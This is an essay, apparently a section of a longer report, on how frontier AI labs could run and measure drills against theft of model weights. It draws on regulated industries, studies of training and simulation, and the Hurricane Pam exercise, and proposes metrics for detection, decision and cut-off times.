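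OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that labs should have to document the safety of frontier training based on reinforcement learning before continuing it. Drill results would be an obvious part of that documentation, but no lab appears to publish how often it holds drills, what happens in them or how its staff perform.

### Industries that have to test themselves

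No law appears to require an AI lab to rehearse the theft of its weights at fixed intervals. Nuclear plants, banks and power companies do have to test their defences or their response plans:

| Sector | Minimum interval | Who plays the attacker | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plants | 3 years for tests by the regulator; plants also run their own every year | A trained mock attack force, supplied by the industry | The plant must correct or temporarily cover serious weaknesses before the inspectors leave |
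| Important financial firms in the EU | 3 years, unless the authority sets another interval | Professional testers, usually from outside the firm | The firm gives the authority a plan for repairs |
| Operators of the more critical parts of the US power grid | 15 months | Nobody has to; a tabletop is enough | The operator records the lessons and updates its plan within 90 days |

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires mock attacks on nuclear plants. The definition of failure is unusually clear. A plant fails if the attackers could have destroyed a complete set of equipment whose loss might damage the nuclear fuel. Plants know the dates well in advance, partly for safety, because armed guards are on duty during the exercise. The tests therefore show how guards fight when they expect an attack, but not whether they would notice an unexpected one.

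In the early years, Wackenhut managed the mock attack force while also guarding nearly half of the country's plants, so it could be testing its own guards. It also guarded Y-12 during the compromised exercise of 2003. An AI lab could have the same problem if one security firm both built its defences and ran its drills.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to what a lab needs. It requires threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the groups most likely to attack a particular firm. The testers work on live systems, in an active phase that lasts at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders have to notice the attack as well as respond to it. A firm may sometimes use its own staff as testers, but it must hire outsiders for at least every third test, and the largest banks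 must always hire outsiders. The test has no pass mark, so a firm whose defenders notice nothing for 12 weeks still completes it, provided the firm cooperates and plans its repairs.

The power grid's rule is the least demanding. Under CIP-008, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an operator can test its response plan with a tabletop exercise, a live exercise or a response to a real reportable incident. An operator can be fined for skipping the test but not for performing badly in it. Operators therefore have little reason to hide poor results, but also little reason to choose a difficult scenario.

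The 90-day deadline would be worth copying at a lab, but three years between tests would be too long. Labs replace their models and computing clusters so often that the latest results could be for systems that no longer exist.

### Evidence from controlled studies

The largest recent trial of a security drill tested training against phishing, the use of fake emails to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Many companies send their staff harmless imitations and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health to different kinds of lesson or to none, and sent ten imitation campaigns over eight months. On average, the trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones.

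Most people who clicked spent less than a minute on the lesson, and many closed it at once. Those who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fall for later emails. People who finish a lesson are probably more careful to begin with, so that figure doesn't reliably measure the lesson's effect.

Unlike a theft of weights, phishing is common, each employee faces it alone, and a moment's inattention is enough to fall for it. The trial therefore shows little about whether a response team gets faster with practice, but it is a good reason not to assume that staff learn from a drill just because they took part.

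The trial also shows that drill results depend on how hard the deception is to spot. About 1.8% of employees clicked on a fake request to update a password, while 30.8% clicked on a fake notice of a change to the holiday policy. A manager who sent the holiday email one year and the password email the next would see the click rate fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything. A lab that compares its detection times from year to year therefore has to keep the staged thefts about equally hard to spot.

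Hospitals have also studied how teams handle rare emergencies, a problem closer to the one AI labs face. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps when they had a written checklist for the crisis and 23% when they didn't. This is good evidence for short playbooks, since the teams had the same skills in both conditions. But the trial did not involve real patients, and each crisis was obvious, so it did not test whether anyone would notice a subtle one.

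Evidence on real patients is mixed. In *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (2008), Draycott, Crofts and colleagues studied births in which the baby's shoulder became stuck. After a Bristol hospital made hands-on training compulsory, the injury rate in these births fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study compared earlier years with later ones, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed, but such a large fall in the injury staff had practised avoiding is encouraging.

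A later randomised trial in Scottish maternity units, by Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues (2020), found no clear effect of similar training on the share of full-term babies born in poor condition. This outcome was much broader than the injuries in Bristol, and many things besides an emergency can affect it. The two studies suggest that practice can help with a specific manual task, and that a programme that succeeds at one hospital may not work as well everywhere. For a lab, it seems wiser to practise cutting off a cluster until it is routine than to hope a general exercise will improve security.

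### Correlations and opinions

Research on disaster exercises is weak, considering how many take place. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of hospital training for mass-casualty incidents and found too little evidence to say whether any particular method worked. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) found that studies mostly relied on participants' own reports of their knowledge and confidence, usually collected soon after the exercise. Few compared how people with and without practice handled a real emergency.

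It is hard to test whether drills improve the response to real disasters, because disasters are rare, they differ from one another, and researchers can't randomly assign them to cities. Participants' confidence is poor evidence that a drill worked, since a badly designed exercise can also raise it. Their reports are more reliable when they describe a specific fault, such as a phone number that didn't work, because someone else can check it.

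Companies that sell security services publish much more impressive figures. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2022 put the average cost of a breach $2.66 million lower at companies that had a response team and regularly tested their plan than at companies that did neither. In the 2023 edition, companies with high levels of planning and testing had costs $1.49 million lower than those with low levels.

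These are correlations. A company that tests its response plan probably also keeps better logs, employs more security staff and finds breaches earlier, and any of these could lower the cost. IBM sells incident response and exercises, so it benefits when readers credit testing for the savings. The figures also provide almost no evidence about the theft of a frontier model, which is far outside the range of breaches that IBM studies.

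Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, has compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later insurance claims. This method is better in one respect, because the companies answered before they knew whether they would suffer a breach. In a 2025 analysis, it found that companies that practised responding to breaches were somewhat less likely to suffer one. But talking through a response does little to keep attackers out. The more natural explanation is that well-run companies both hold exercises and suffer fewer breaches. Marsh sells advice on cyber risk, including exercises, but it also has a commercial interest in knowing which precautions reduce claims.

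There is moderately good evidence that checklists help and that practising a specific task can help, but poor evidence that exercises in general reduce the damage from rare disasters. The most defensible reason to hold a drill is to find faults, and its value then depends on whether somebody fixes them.

### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials spent five days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, planning the response to an invented storm called Hurricane Pam. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow category 3 hurricane pushed water over the levees around New Orleans, flooded the city and killed more than 60,000 people. Thirteen months after the exercise, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans.

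The Pam scenario was wrong in some respects. Katrina killed far fewer people than projected, though still well over a thousand, and much of the water came through broken levees rather than over the top. But as in the scenario, thousands of people were stranded in a flooded city and local services were overwhelmed.

The officials also recognised that survivors would need many buses, but they had not finished the plan for providing them when Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. Buses did not reach the Superdome, the stadium where many survivors were sheltering, in large numbers until 1 September. The Senate committee that investigated the response reported in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) that follow-up work on Pam had stalled for lack of money, and that one workshop fell through because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

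Rescuers used parts of the plans that came out of Pam, including arrangements for taking people by boat to high ground and for setting up temporary medical stations. Thirteen months was also a short time to prepare for a disaster on that scale, and too short to rebuild the levees. The shortage of buses is harder to excuse, because officials knew about it and it would have been much cheaper to fix than the levees.

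Repairs would be easier for an AI lab than for Louisiana, because the lab controls nearly everything it would need to fix. It could still fail to act on a drill's results in the same way. Suppose a drill shows that the cut-off for one cluster doesn't work, but the engineer who could fix it is busy preparing a model for release. Unless someone senior has already agreed to give such repairs priority, the release will probably come first. The lab should therefore set aside engineering time for repairs before the drill starts, and name a person who can delay other work to get them done. Each fault then needs an owner, a deadline and a second test.

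### What a weight-theft drill should measure

A drill for the theft of model weights should separately time how long the lab takes to detect the copying, decide what to do and cut off access. It needs a stand-in for the weights, such as a file of random data stored and protected in the same way. A red team copies this file to a server the lab owns, without telling the on-call staff when. As in the EU's tests of banks, a few people who aren't part of the response know about the drill and can stop it if something goes wrong.

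| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first byte out until a person opens the alert |
| Time to decide | From then until someone orders a cut-off |
| Time to cut | From the order until the last byte leaves |
| Data lost | What the outside server received, as a share of a compressed copy |
| Copies found | Share of all copies of the weights, including some planted for the drill, that staff can list within an hour |
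| Reconstruction | Difference between what staff conclude from the logs and what really left |
| Time to first notice | From the order until a prepared message reaches a named contact at an outside authority |
| Repairs | Share of faults from the last drill that passed a second test by the agreed date |

When a drill measures how long it takes to cut off a cluster, timing should stop when data stops arriving at the outside server, not when someone reports having disconnected the cluster, because a cut-off can fail, as OpenAI's did in September.

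Suppose a lab limits outbound traffic to 100 megabits a second, and in a drill its staff take 40 minutes to detect a simulated theft, 25 to decide what to do and 15 to cut the connection. In those 80 minutes, 60 gigabytes can leave. That is 6% of a one-terabyte model, but 96% of a copy compressed to 62.5 gigabytes. Halving the detection time reduces the loss to 45 gigabytes, or 72% of the compressed copy, while halving the traffic limit reduces it to 30 gigabytes, or 48%. In this example, lowering the limit helps more than detecting the theft faster, but the lab could only know that by measuring both its outbound traffic rate and its response times.

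The drill also has to include some harmless large transfers. Otherwise a team could get a perfect score by disconnecting the cluster whenever it saw a large transfer. Staff should get credit for checking the register and letting a planned backup continue, because they will face many more backups than thefts.

One successful drill proves very little. If staff catch all of n independent staged thefts, the highest rate of missed thefts that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

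1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A team that detects the theft in its only drill could still miss up to 95% of thefts, at 95% confidence. With no misses, that upper limit falls to about 53% after four drills, 26% after ten, and 6% after 52. No lab can hold a full live drill every week, but it can mix a fake transfer into its real alerts that often, as airports do with threat images. These weekly tests would provide enough data to measure detection, so full drills, perhaps two to four a year, can concentrate on the decision and the cut-off. At least some full drills should take place at a weekend, when OpenAI's alerts arrived.

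A lab's median time to stop a staged theft can hide the slowest time, which matters most. If a lab stops three staged thefts in 20 minutes, 30 minutes and 10 hours, the median is 30 minutes. But a thief who can choose when to act will choose conditions like those in the 10-hour drill. The lab should therefore report the slowest time and find out what caused it.

### Cost, leaks and false confidence

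The most obvious objection to drills is their cost. If 20 people spend four hours on a drill at $150 an hour each, and the interruption costs another $50,000, the total is $62,000. If a completed theft would cause a $10 billion loss, the drill is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of such a theft by more than about 1 in 160,000.

This calculation proves less than it seems to, since almost any precaution looks cheap next to $10 billion. The drill should instead be compared with other work the same people could do in those hours, such as repairing a cut-off they already know is broken. Repairs to known faults should usually come first. But a lab doesn't know all its faults, and some tests take little time. A few engineers can time the cut-off on a replica cluster in an afternoon without interrupting anyone's research.

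A drill's records can also help a thief, because the plan describes how to take the weights and the report describes what the monitoring missed. A lab should keep both off its ordinary document systems and show each person only what they need to make a repair. It could still publish how many drills it held and how long each step took, without saying how the red team got in. The US nuclear regulator similarly sends Congress an annual public summary of its mock attacks and keeps the details secret.

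An insider who knows the date is a more serious danger, because he could copy the real weights during the drill and hope that everyone assumes the traffic is part of it. The people running the drill should check continuously that the only data leaving is the dummy file, and end the drill immediately if they see any other suspicious transfer. Staff should treat every alert as real until they call back someone on a short list, using a known number, and that person tells them otherwise.

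Critics are also right that drills can create false confidence, as good test results did at Y-12. A lab can reduce this risk by hiring testers who didn't build its defences, keeping the scenarios secret from the staff being tested, and not tying either group's pay to the results. It should also record which attackers the red team could plausibly imitate. A few contractors working for a month may be a fair test of whether the lab can stop a criminal gang. But if they fail to steal the model weights, that is only weak evidence that the lab could stop an intelligence service, which can spend years on the attempt and recruit someone on the night shift.
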